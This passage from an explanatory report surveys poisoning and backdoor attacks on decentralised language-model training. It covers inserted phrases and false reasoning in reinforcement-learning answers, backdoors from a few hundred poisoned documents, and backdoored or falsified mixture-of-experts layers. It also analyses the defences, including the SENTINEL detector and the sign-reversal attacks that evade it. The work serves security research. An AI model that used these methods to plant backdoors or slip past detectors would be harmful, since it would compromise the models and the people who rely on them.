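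The attacker's answers reached the right result, so they earned the full reward, but they contained something extra. One attack added an irrelevant phrase at the start of the reasoning, another added the false sum 2 + 2 = 5, and a third, in the programming task, added a call to a software library that the attacker might control. The fourth used correct answers that were needlessly long, which would make the finished model more expensive to run.

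These additions spread because every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whether or not it helped to reach the result. Training repeatedly reinforces the inserted phrase because it stays the same across questions, while the useful steps vary.

The advantage also explains why a minority of poisoned answers is enough. Suppose a share p of the answers to a question are poisoned and correct, and all the others are wrong. The mean reward is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so each poisoned answer has an advantage of

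(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

Multiplying this by p gives the combined pull of all the poisoned answers, √(p(1 − p)). It peaks at 0.5 when half the answers are poisoned, but is still 0.43 when only a quarter are, because each poisoned answer has a stronger pull when there are fewer of them.

Poisoned answers influence training less as the honest models improve. In a group of 12 answers where three are poisoned and correct, each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73 if all nine honest answers are wrong. If six of the nine are right, the advantage drops to 0.58, and the six correct honest answers, which don't contain the inserted phrase, have the same advantage. This is consistent with what happened when Blagoev and colleagues repeated the attacks on models with 3 billion parameters. Most attacks took longer to succeed, though the inserted phrase still spread to more than half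 of the answers within 20 rounds.

Blagoev and colleagues also tried two filters. One runs each incoming answer through the honest participant's own model and rejects it if any token is not among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The other uses a separate language model, with 14 billion parameters, to judge whether the answer is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content. If the answer fails this check, its reward becomes zero.

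| Attack | Effect on honest models without a filter | Token filter | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | In nearly 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Effective | Effective |
| Outside code library | In just over 50% of answers | Effective | Effective |
| False sum | In about 90% of relevant answers | Ineffective | Effective only after about round 50 |
| Longer answers | Length more than doubled | Ineffective | Ineffective |

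The token filter missed the false sum because a small model ranks "5" among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". With the judge in place, the false sum still spread at first, but the honest models later unlearned it. Neither filter could stop the longer answers. The model under training had written them, so every token was likely enough to pass the token filter, and the judge detected no fault in their content. A limit on length would help, but it has to suit the task, since some problems need long answers.

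The token filter takes little compute, but it works only if all participants hold the same model. The judge works without this condition, but it makes mistakes. In a separate test on 100 poisoned answers of each kind, it accepted 3.75% of those with the inserted phrase and 1.5% of those with the false sum. It also rejected a quarter of the correct solutions supplied with the mathematics dataset. An honest answer that the judge rejects gets no reward, so the model learns to avoid a good solution.

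These figures depended heavily on having the judge write out its criticisms before deciding. When the same judge gave only a verdict, it accepted 86% of the answers with the inserted phrase. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 96% of the honest solutions but missed 37% of the inserted phrases, often because it did not mention them in its criticism. Blagoev and colleagues also let the models under training act as their own judges. These models ended up accepting everything, since they received rewards for answers but not for good verdicts.

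Other plausible defences did little. A penalty for moving too far from the original model barely slowed the spread of the inserted phrase and made honest training worse. Hiding the correct answers from participants did not help, because the attacker could usually infer them from the model's most common answers. The way a project assigns questions made more difference. When everyone answered the same questions, the inserted phrase failed to spread if the attacker's share was very small. When participants answered different questions, the false sum spread almost as well at low shares as at higher ones, because no honest answers competed with the attacker's answers to its own questions.

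### How few poisoned documents are enough

A participant can also run the training code faithfully on poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that clean data from everybody else does not dilute the poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

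With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, although the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

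This matters for decentralised projects because robust aggregation relies on only a limited share of participants being malicious, and here that share can be tiny. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. If 1,000 participants each supplied an equal part of the 260 billion tokens for the largest model, one participant could hold all the poison, and it would make up only 0.16% of that participant's data. But Souly and colleagues scattered the poison at random through a single training run. They did not test what happens when all of it arrives through one participant. Other participants' updates may outweigh that participant's update, or a robust aggregation rule may clip it.

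A participant who chooses its own training data can supply the documents directly, which is easier than getting them into a public corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted through comments on web pages would end up in a training set in only 0.13% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which the paper describes as feasible with automation.

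Follow-up work in 2026 confirms that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that makes an AI agent covertly use a tool. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000.

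*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. The backdoor makes an agent produce a command of the attacker's choice. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens, and all later training was clean. Each prompt was tried 32 times. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the command appeared at least once for 13% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% in one with 1.7 billion and 93% in one with 4 billion. The poisoned models matched clean models on ordinary tests.

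The attack by Hu and colleagues used more than 200 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned text to about that smaller amount, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. This was a single run with the less effective trigger, which had reached 10.5% with the full amount. A few hundred documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few can reliably plant a harmful action that survives later training.

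Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, all written for a user called Michael by a model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when the name Michael appeared and never otherwise. According to them, without the ordinary lists for contrast, nothing in the training data links German to the name rather than to the task of listing numbers. A validator who trained a test model on one participant's data alone could therefore find nothing wrong, even though the same data would create a backdoor once mixed with everyone else's.

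### What staged attacks cannot settle

The experiments on decentralised training used small models. Ersoy and colleagues used 1 billion parameters and Blagoev and colleagues at most 3 billion, whereas Covenant-72B has 72 billion. There is no reliable way to extrapolate from these small models to large ones. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor through their training text, but most of the attacks by Blagoev and colleagues worked more slowly on the larger of their two models.

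The results also depend on the attackers the researchers chose. Blagoev and colleagues designed their attacks without a filter in mind, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the judge might write answers that manipulate it. The experiments therefore show, at most, that the filters work against these four attacks, and a determined opponent could do better. In other respects the experiments favoured the attackers, who held a quarter of the places or the sole copy of a stage and faced no deposit, reputation score or threat of expulsion. The single-stage experiment had no defence, so its 6% figure shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed against a project that checks its participants' work.

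Most of these experiments also test one attack at a time, which can make each attack look harmless. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned two successive stages of a centralised training process, fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human preferences. A backdoor from the fine-tuning stage seemed to disappear after clean reinforcement learning, and poisoned preferences alone had almost no effect. Poisoning both stages produced a working backdoor in models with 4 billion parameters or more, though not in one with 1.7 billion. If different strangers contribute to each stage, a project that tests the stages separately could find no problem in either and still release a compromised model.

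## Experiments with falsified and backdoored experts

Unlike a participant who holds a pipeline stage and processes every token, one who holds an expert processes only the tokens that the gating network sends to it. Ryabinin and Gusev expected this to limit the harm a malicious participant could do. Later experiments suggest that they were right about most experts, but that a few experts matter to every input and a backdoor only needs to affect inputs that contain its trigger.

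### Learning@home

Ryabinin and Gusev designed their system, Learning@home, for thousands of home computers that might drop out at any time. Each computer hosts some experts and runs its own gating network. To find the machine that holds a chosen expert, it uses a distributed hash table, a directory split among the participants. The table also holds recent copies of the experts' weights, so when a volunteer leaves, another can take over their experts. If an expert doesn't respond in time, the requesting computer leaves it out and rescales the other gate weights to add up to 1.

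In one test, Ryabinin and Gusev trained a small language model with 256 experts spread over 16 layers, and 10% of requests to experts failed. The model did slightly better with these failures than without them, probably because the random gaps kept it from memorising a small training text. They tested failures and delays, but not false answers. When a machine crashes, it sends nothing, so the other machines skip it. A malicious machine can send a false answer on time and in the right shape, and the other machines would include it like any other.

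They did acknowledge that a single expert could compromise the output of the whole network. Their example is NaN, the value computers use for "not a number". Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. A filter can easily catch NaN, but ordinary wrong numbers also spread, because attention layers let each token draw on earlier ones. A false result for one token can therefore affect later tokens that never passed through the malicious expert.

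Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the gating network's output. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists one in each mixture-of-experts layer of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The containment argument doesn't apply to shared experts.

### Experts that a model cannot lose

A few ordinary experts are just as important. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed experts from finished models. Removing experts at random from a Qwen3 model with 6,144 experts across all its layers left its average score on nine tests at about 70%. Removing three particular experts cut the average to 55% and the score on school mathematics problems from 90% to 42%. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten of the 15,677 experts cut the score on a harder mathematics test from 98% to 4%, while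 random removals again made no difference.

Su and colleagues call these super experts. They sit in the early layers, and their outputs contain a few numbers far larger than any others. Each layer adds its result to a running total that later layers receive, so the large numbers persist through the network. The attention layers come to depend on these numbers, and the normal pattern of attention collapses without them.

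The random removals support Ryabinin and Gusev, since most experts can be removed without a noticeable effect. But the super experts are the same for any input text, and further training doesn't change them. Su and colleagues have published a tool that finds them, so an attacker can identify them in any public model. A participant who hosts a random 10% of the experts has a 27% chance of holding at least one of Qwen3's three super experts, and a 65% chance of holding at least one of DeepSeek-R1's ten. A project could use the same tool to keep these few experts on trusted machines. That would not deal with every threat, because a malicious host can do worse than return nothing, and Su and colleagues did not test false outputs.

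### What the gating network can and cannot learn

*When MoE Meets Blockchain* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of false outputs. The researchers trained a model with ten experts on ten machines to classify images from either Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, or CIFAR-10. Three experts were active for each image. The machines that held experts 7, 8 and 9 were malicious and added random noise to their experts.

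When Zhu and colleagues ran the attack during training, the gating network learned to send far fewer images to the three false experts. When they started the attack only after honest training, the gating network kept sending those experts many images.

The gradient explains the difference. The gating network gives each expert a raw score sᵢ and converts the scores of the active experts into the weights wᵢ. If y is the layer's output and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, the gradient for an expert's score is

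∂L/∂sᵢ = wᵢ × g · (Eᵢ(x) − y)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A positive value means that relying more on this expert would increase the loss, so training lowers its score.

In the earlier example, two active experts had weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and a false result of (10, −8) from expert 2 moved the layer's output from (1, 1) to (4, −2). If (1, 1) is the correct output and the loss is half the squared distance from it, g is (3, −3). The gradient for expert 2's score is 0.25 × (3 × 6 + (−3) × (−6)) = 9, and for expert 1 it is −9. With a step size of 0.1, one update reduces expert 2's weight from 0.25 to about 0.05.

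This calculation requires the correct answer, which nobody has once the model is in use. The gating network also sets its scores from the input alone, so a false output cannot affect them. A participant who behaves honestly throughout training and cheats afterwards therefore keeps a full share of the traffic.

Even in training, avoiding the false experts did not fully protect the model. Its accuracy still fell, and the honest experts had to do most of the work, which Zhu and colleagues say encourages overfitting. Large models may get less protection than this small one did, because their developers often penalise uneven use of experts. A common penalty, which Pan and colleagues describe, is proportional to

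N × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of the routed tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is its average gate probability. With ten equally busy experts, the sum comes to 1. If the gating network ignores three experts and divides the work evenly among the other seven, it rises to 10 × 7 × (1/7)² = 1.43. The penalty then pushes traffic back towards the malicious machines. And an expert with a backdoor that leaves the training loss unchanged gives the gating network no reason to avoid it in the first place.

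### Letting machines vote on each result

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, B-MoE, has every machine compute every active expert, so that false results stand out:

1. The computers that maintain a blockchain run the gating network and record which experts are active.
2. Every machine downloads all the active experts from shared storage, runs them and submits the results.
3. The blockchain computers compare the results for each expert, keep the one that most machines agree on, and combine the accepted results into the model's output.
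4. During training, the machines also update the experts and submit hashes of the new weights. The storage network keeps the version that the majority produced.

With this scheme, training under attack worked almost as well as ordinary training without an attack. Accuracy after training was 45% higher on Fashion-MNIST and 67% higher on CIFAR-10 than for an unprotected model under attack. When the attack began only after training, the gains were 66% on Fashion-MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10.

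Zhu and colleagues had the malicious machines collude by submitting identical false results. This is a stricter test than independent noise, because no two noisy results would match and even a small group of honest machines would win the vote. Once more than half the machines were malicious, the false results won the vote and accuracy collapsed. The blockchain has its own 50% limit, because whoever controls more than half of its computing power can decide what it records.

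B-MoE's protection requires ten times as many expert runs. In this setup, an ordinary mixture of experts runs three experts per image, while B-MoE runs three on each of ten machines, or 30 in all. The delay also increased, mainly because of the extra traffic and the time the blockchain computers took to agree. Since any machine may have to run any expert, participants also lose much of the benefit of dividing up a model that is too big for each of them.

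The experiment was also very small. Each expert for the clothing images has about 200,000 parameters, and Zhu and colleagues simulated all ten machines on one computer with two graphics processors. Their method assumes that honest machines return identical results. This is easy to satisfy in a simulation, but machines with different hardware can return slightly different numbers for the same calculation. Random noise is a crude attack, but this matters little if results must match exactly, because the comparison would catch even a tiny change. If the comparison has to allow for differences between machines, an attacker can hide a small change within the tolerance.

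### How many replicas are enough

A larger project would have to give each expert to a few machines instead of all of them. Suppose that 20% of machines are malicious and that the project assigns r replicas of each expert at random from a large pool. The attackers capture an expert if they hold more than half of its replicas. With three replicas, they need two or three of them, so the probability is

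3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or 10.4%. With five replicas it is 5.8%. This may sound tolerable, but a layer with 64 experts gives the attackers 64 chances. The probability that they capture at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.058)⁶⁴, or about 98%.

| Replicas per expert | Chance of capturing a given expert | Chance of capturing at least one of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 98% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 72% |
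| 15 | 0.42% | 24% |
| 21 | 0.10% | 6% |
| 29 | 0.014% | 0.9% |

Getting the risk below 1% therefore takes 29 replicas of each expert, and 29 times the computation. Real models have more experts than this. Pan and colleagues list 512 for Qwen3-Next, and with five replicas each, the attackers would capture about 30 of them. But the number of replicas needed grows slowly with the number of experts. For all 6,144 experts in the Qwen3 model that Su and colleagues studied, 49 replicas each would be enough. A project could also give the three super experts far more replicas than the rest.

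The requirement falls sharply if a project treats any disagreement as an alarm instead of accepting the majority's result. Attackers then need to control all five of an expert's replicas to pass off a false result unnoticed. The probability of this is 0.032% for a given expert and about 2% for at least one of 64. However, a single malicious replica can raise a false alarm, and 67% of experts would have at least one, so this approach is practical only if the project can settle disputes without much extra work.

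These figures assume that attackers cannot influence the assignment. If participants choose which experts to host, three malicious machines are enough to capture an expert with five replicas. A Sybil attack also raises the malicious share. If 40% of machines are malicious, the chance of capturing a given expert with five replicas is 32%. Frequently reassigning replicas prevents an attacker from holding the same expert for long, but each reassignment gives the attacker a new chance to capture it, and a false weight update that wins one vote stays in the model.

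### Backdoors in rarely used experts

Voting only confirms that the machines ran the expert they were given. If that expert already contains a backdoor, the honest machines will all compute the same harmful answer. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) investigated such an attack in *BADMOE*, in which the attacker downloads a public mixture-of-experts model, inserts a backdoor and uploads the result as an improved version.

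For their attack, Wang and colleagues chose two experts in one layer that the model seldom used for a particular task. They then found a two-token trigger that the gating network already tended to send to these experts, and fine-tuned the experts to produce a chosen answer when the trigger appeared. They left the gating network unchanged. Only 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger.

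The experiments covered three models on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting news by topic and answering general requests. The backdoor worked more than 98% of the time for most combinations of model and task. It was least effective when the task was classifying emotions in tweets, where its average success rate ranged from 62% to 93% across the models. Performance on normal inputs stayed close to that of honestly fine-tuned models. On 2,464 inputs without the trigger, two of the models never gave the attacker's answer and the third gave it once, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose the backdoor.

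Wang and colleagues also replaced the two altered experts with their original versions, and the attack then failed on all 200 triggered inputs. Replacing two other experts had no effect on the attack. So the backdoor depends on the two altered experts, but they may not be enough, because the attack also slightly changed the attention layers. A participant who hosts only an expert couldn't make those changes, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the attack works without them.

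Rarely used experts made the attack more reliable, but it also worked with others. When Wang and colleagues tried to make Mixtral insult the user, the backdoor worked 98% of the time with the least-used experts, 81% with random ones and 85% with the most-used. The choice of experts hardly mattered when the task was sorting news. An expert that is rarely used on one task can also be heavily used on another. In one test, the two altered experts were the most-used in their layer when the model summarised conversations, and the summaries were as good as before. Guarding only the experts that are rarely used overall would therefore miss some attacks.

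Most defences did badly. Seven general methods for removing or blocking backdoors all left a success rate above 80% on Mixtral, and further fine-tuning on 4,000 clean examples left 92.5%. Two methods designed for mixture-of-experts models worked better but damaged the model:

| Defence | Model | Backdoor success | Quality of answers (out of 10) | Accuracy on an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
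| None | Mixtral | 100% | 5.9 | 75% |
| Remove rarely used experts | Mixtral | 0% | 3.3 | 46% |
| Bypass the least-used experts | Mixtral | 18% | 5.3 | 56% |
| None | OLMoE | 100% | 5.4 | 52% |
| Remove rarely used experts | OLMoE | 0% | 2.9 | 24% |
| Bypass the least-used experts | OLMoE | 0.5% | 4.5 | 47% |

Wang and colleagues then compared the backdoored Mixtral with a trusted copy of the original. The comparison identified both altered experts, but the changes were about as large as those from honest fine-tuning, so their size did not show whether they were malicious. A test based on the size of the experts' outputs was more informative, flagging 55% of the test prompts on the backdoored model and 1% on an honestly fine-tuned one. A list of altered experts is enough to reject a downloaded model that is supposed to be unchanged, but in decentralised training every expert is supposed to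 change, so the list would include them all.

### Backdoored routing

An attacker who controls the gating network can send triggered inputs to any expert they choose. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind called BadSwitch. The attacker first measures which experts' gradients react most strongly to a trigger, then retrains the model so that inputs with the trigger can use only those experts, while other inputs can use any.

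Across three models, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on classification tasks and 53% to 100% on text generation. On one model, it worked 90% of the time with the most sensitive experts but only 42% and 53% with two random selections. A filter that removes suspicious words lowered the success rate by 5 to 26 percentage points, and retraining part of the model on clean data lowered it by 7 to 16.

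These results depend on a special routing rule for triggered inputs. When Wang and colleagues ran BadSwitch with a normal gating network, its average success rate never exceeded 16%, because the network seldom sent triggered inputs to the prepared experts. They had to adapt the attack to different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the attack's success depends heavily on who runs the gating network. In Learning@home, each computer runs its own gating network, so a participant who hosts only experts cannot impose a routing rule on the others.

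A gating network's weights can also be malicious. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes an attack called load hijack, which trains a poisoned gating network to steer inputs that contain a trigger towards chosen experts. If one machine hosts those experts, the whole system may have to wait for it. A project that distributes a gating network therefore has to protect that network's weights as well as the experts'.

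### Models assembled from contributed experts

Some models take whole experts from outside organisations. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lets the owners of private data each train an expert and share only that expert. Each owner starts from the same public model, adds a second expert to every mixture-of-experts layer, and trains the new experts on private data while everything inherited from the public model stays fixed (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025, *FlexOlmo*). This trains each contribution to work with the public model, and therefore with other contributions that the owner has never seen.

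Shi and colleagues combined a public expert with seven others trained on data, such as news, code and academic papers, that stood in for private collections. The full model has 37 billion parameters and averaged 52.4 across 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

The containment argument is weak for a model like this. Each layer activates four of its eight experts for each token, so the average expert processes half of the tokens. With 32 layers, nearly every token will pass through a given expert in at least one layer.

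Contributors also influence how many inputs their experts receive. Each contributor supplies a router embedding, rᵢ, a list of numbers that summarises its data. The gating network scores an expert by multiplying matching entries of rᵢ and the input x and adding the results. Suppose the public expert scores 2 on some input and a contributed expert scores 1.5. If the contributor doubles every number in rᵢ, its expert's score rises to 3 and overtakes the public expert's. A malicious contributor could do this to attract inputs unrelated to its data. Whoever assembles the model could limit the size of these embeddings or retrain them. Shi and colleagues suggest optional retraining on public data to improve quality, but they did not test it against malicious contributors, and their main experiments did not include any.

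### Vetting an expert whose data are private

Nobody else can repeat an expert's training if the data are private, so vetting has to rely on the finished weights. Contributions have to be tested in combination, because specialists perform badly outside their field. Each of the seven contributed experts in FlexOlmo had a lower average score by itself (29.5 to 41.8) than the public model. A validator who rejected every expert that scored below the public model would have rejected all seven, although together they raised the average by ten points.

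Comparing experts with one another poses the same problem that unusual data cause for robust aggregation. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), which studies language models that share their internal states, points out that an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw information that the others did not. Dolatabadi and colleagues have tried their statistical detector, SENTINEL, on mixture-of-experts models, but an expert that arrives already trained has no honest history to compare it with.

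Searching the weights for a backdoor is not reliable either. Wang and colleagues tested BAIT, a scanner that tries to recover the answer an attacker wants, on six backdoored models, and it flagged none of them. Lowering its threshold wouldn't have solved the problem, because the honest versions of OLMoE received more suspicious scores than the backdoored ones. A cryptographic proof could in principle show that an expert came from a particular dataset without revealing the data, but the dataset might itself be poisoned.

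Privacy also limits how much contributors are willing to reveal. Shi and colleagues tested whether an expert leaks its training data by giving models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and checking whether they reproduced the next part. The mathematics expert alone leaked 1.6% of the documents and the combined model 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for a model that was not trained on them. For sensitive data, they recommend differential privacy, a training method that uses noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single document. This protects the data's owner but does not show a validator that the data were harmless.

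FlexOlmo makes it easy to remove a contributor, because deleting an expert and its router embedding removes everything its owner added, without retraining. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. If users report a harmful answer, the operator can leave out one expert at a time and see when the answer disappears. Once somebody has come across the trigger, this could work against a backdoor like the one Wang and colleagues built, which failed without its two altered experts.

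Newer designs make removal less complete. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. They found that keeping the shared layers fixed, as FlexOlmo does, made the experts much worse at this stage. Their method, BAR, therefore lets contributors change the attention layers during reinforcement learning and then averages the versions. The resulting model, with four new experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, scored 49.1 overall, compared with 47.8 for a single model that repeated the later training on all the data.

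A contributor to such a model can affect every token through the shared layers, even when the gating network never chooses that contributor's expert. Averaging the shared layers does not prevent this, because a malicious contributor can enlarge their changes to compensate. Deleting the expert would leave those changes in place, so the operator would also have to average the shared layers again without that contributor and then retrain the gating network.

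## Trials of statistical detectors

Statistical detectors are meant to identify who sent a false contribution, whereas robust aggregation limits the damage it can do, usually without identifying the sender. A detector estimates what an honest contribution should look like, from other participants' work or from the recent past, and flags anything that differs too much. This takes far less computation than repeating the work, but a flag shows only that a contribution is unusual. A detector can therefore flag honest contributions that are unusual and miss false ones that look ordinary.

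Dolatabadi and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research developed SENTINEL, a detector for pipeline parallelism, and tested it on language models with up to 4 billion parameters.

### How SENTINEL compares machines

Copies of the same pipeline stage work on different batches, so their activations never match number for number, but they should stay within a similar range. For each stage, a verifier, one of the trusted machines that relay all traffic between stages, keeps a moving average of the activations:

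m_new = β × m_old + (1 − β) × (mean of the activations from all copies of the stage)

With β = 0.9, this average draws mainly on the last ten steps or so. A second moving average, with β = 0.8, covers the gradients that travel backwards. At every step, the verifier measures how far each machine's output is from the moving average in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference is the average gap between corresponding numbers.
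- The normalised Euclidean distance is the average squared gap after rescaling both lists to the same mean and spread, so it responds to the pattern of the numbers and ignores their overall size.
- The sign flip ratio is the share of numbers whose sign differs from the sign in the moving average.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets of numbers onto random directions and measures how far one set of projected values would have to shift to match the other.

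The verifier also keeps the distances from the last 100 steps and finds their quartiles, q₁, q₂ and q₃, the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of them lie. It flags a machine if any of its four distances, Γ, satisfies

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k × (q₃ − q₁)

The conventional value of k is 1.5. The verifier adjusts this limit during training so that only a small chosen share of past honest distances, such as 1%, would fall outside it.

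Suppose the activations contain only three numbers, the moving average is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the past mean absolute differences have quartiles of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.14. With k = 1.5, a distance passes if it is within 0.09 of the median, so between 0.01 and 0.19. A machine that returns (2.1, −1.1, 0.4) has a distance of 0.1 and passes. If an attacker reverses the signs to return (−2.1, 1.1, −0.4), the distance is (4.1 + 2.1 + 0.9) / 3 = 2.37, and the verifier flags it. The verifier excludes flagged outputs from the moving average. If the outputs that passed average (2.1, −1.1, 0.4), the new moving average is (2.01, −1.01, 0.49).

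### From a flag to a ban

Each flag adds one violation to a machine's count, and the verifier bans the machine at five. The verifier removes one violation after 100 clean steps in a row. It bans a machine immediately for a distance 100 times above the threshold.

When a verifier flags a machine, it alerts the verifiers at later stages, which mark any further anomalies in that batch as inherited and don't count them as violations. They also exclude the batch from their statistics. On the backward pass, the verifiers send the stored average gradient instead of the one computed from the corrupted batch. Training continues at its normal pace, and the attacker sees no sign of detection until the ban.

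A change in training sometimes makes many honest machines deviate from the average at the same time. If a verifier flags more than half of the machines in a stage at once, it treats the flags as the result of such a change and clears them. This rule is safe only if most machines in the stage are honest.

### What the detector caught

In the main tests, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 simulated workers, arranged as 16 stages with eight copies of each. Two of the eight workers in each attacked stage were malicious, but only a quarter of all attackers were active at a time. Training ran for 5,000 steps, and the attacks began after the first 1,000.

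The attacks tested included both sabotage and free-riding. Attackers sent zeros, ones or random numbers, reversed some or all of the signs, added noise, or sent results from 100 steps earlier. One attack adapted the method of Baruch and colleagues, which hides false values within normal variation. For nine of the twelve attacks on activations, the detector banned every attacker and no honest worker, after an average of six to seven steps. This is close to the minimum, since a ban normally takes five violations. For the other three attacks, the detector took between 13 and 71 steps and wrongly accused a few honest workers.

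| Attack | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations: 100 steps old | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations: added noise | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: 100 steps old | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients: hidden noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients: all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
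| Gradients: 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

A harder test made three of the eight workers in each attacked stage malicious (37.5%) and gave each one a randomly chosen attack. On one collection of web text, the published percentages correspond to 36 of 39 attackers caught and seven honest workers accused. Recall, the share of attackers caught, was therefore 92.3%. Precision, the share of accused workers who were really attackers, was 36 out of 43, or 83.7%. The F1 score combines the two:

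F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 87.8%

On two other collections of text, F1 was 86.7% and 89.5%. In all three cases, the final loss was within about 0.01 of the loss without attacks.

When Dolatabadi and colleagues removed the moving average and compared workers only with the average for the current step, precision fell to 23% and the final loss rose to 6.25. In the mixed test, the best single distance measure reached an F1 of 79%, nearly nine points below all four together.

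The researchers also tested attackers that knew the method. Each attacker kept its own moving average and sent values near it that drifted towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught them all. An attacker whose values drifted more slowly might do better, because the thresholds adapt to gradual change.

Results on other models were mixed. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 176 workers finished about 0.05 above its clean loss, and the detector caught 69% of attackers. On two mixture-of-experts models, with 0.4 billion and 1 billion parameters, F1 was 82% and 96%. Each worker in those tests held a whole layer, including all its experts, so the results are little evidence of how well the detector would work on a participant who hosts a single expert and receives only the tokens that the gating network sends there.

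### Attacks that went unnoticed

The detector scored zero on four of the twelve gradient attacks. In these four, attackers reversed either every sign or a random 1%, 10% or 30% of the signs. The detector probably missed them because the gradients a stage receives vary in direction from batch to batch, so their average is close to zero. If the moving average is (0, 0, 0), an honest gradient of (0.02, −0.01, 0.03) and its reversal, (−0.02, 0.01, −0.03), both have a mean absolute difference of 0.02 from it. Activations have a more stable pattern, which is why the detector caught sign reversal in them.

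In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the detector missed all added noise, whether attackers added it to activations or to gradients. In the same model, it caught every attacker who sent old activations, but its precision was only 37.5%. Since 37.5% of the workers in the attacked stages were malicious, flagging every worker there would have given the same result. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that they had not tuned the settings extensively for this model. A public project would face the same difficulty, because it can't tune a detector against attacks it hasn't yet seen.

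They reply that the missed attacks did little harm. Across more than 75 combinations of attack and data, the detector generally caught the attacks that damaged training most. This makes it a fair defence against sabotage that would wreck a run, but the harm from the attacks it misses is not always negligible. The undetected sign attacks raised the final loss by 0.07 to 0.17. At the upper end, perplexity rises from about 46 to 54. The clean 1.2-billion-parameter model finished only 0.10 below the clean 0.6-billion-parameter one, so an undetected attack could more than cancel the gain from doubling the model's size.

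A theorem is meant to support the reply. It states that training with undetected attackers still approaches a point where the gradient is small, and that the remaining error depends on the detection threshold τ. The argument limits the size ε of an attacker's change to

ε ≤ τ / (L × (1 + δ))

where δ is the share of attackers in the stage and L is the most that the distance measure can move per unit of change in its inputs. The limit on harm also includes a factor for how strongly later stages amplify an error, so early stages are usually more vulnerable. But the proof has a gap. It shows that any change smaller than this limit escapes detection, whereas the theorem needs the converse, that any change which escapes detection is smaller than the limit. The sign attacks illustrate the difference. Reversing a gradient changes it by twice its own length, and the distance from the average may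 not move at all.

Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL does not address. They measure harm by the loss, which a backdoor is designed to leave unchanged. No one has tested SENTINEL against the single-stage backdoor of Ersoy and colleagues. If the periodic averaging of weights spread part of that backdoor to honest copies, the verifier would compare one altered copy with another.

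### The trust that SENTINEL needs

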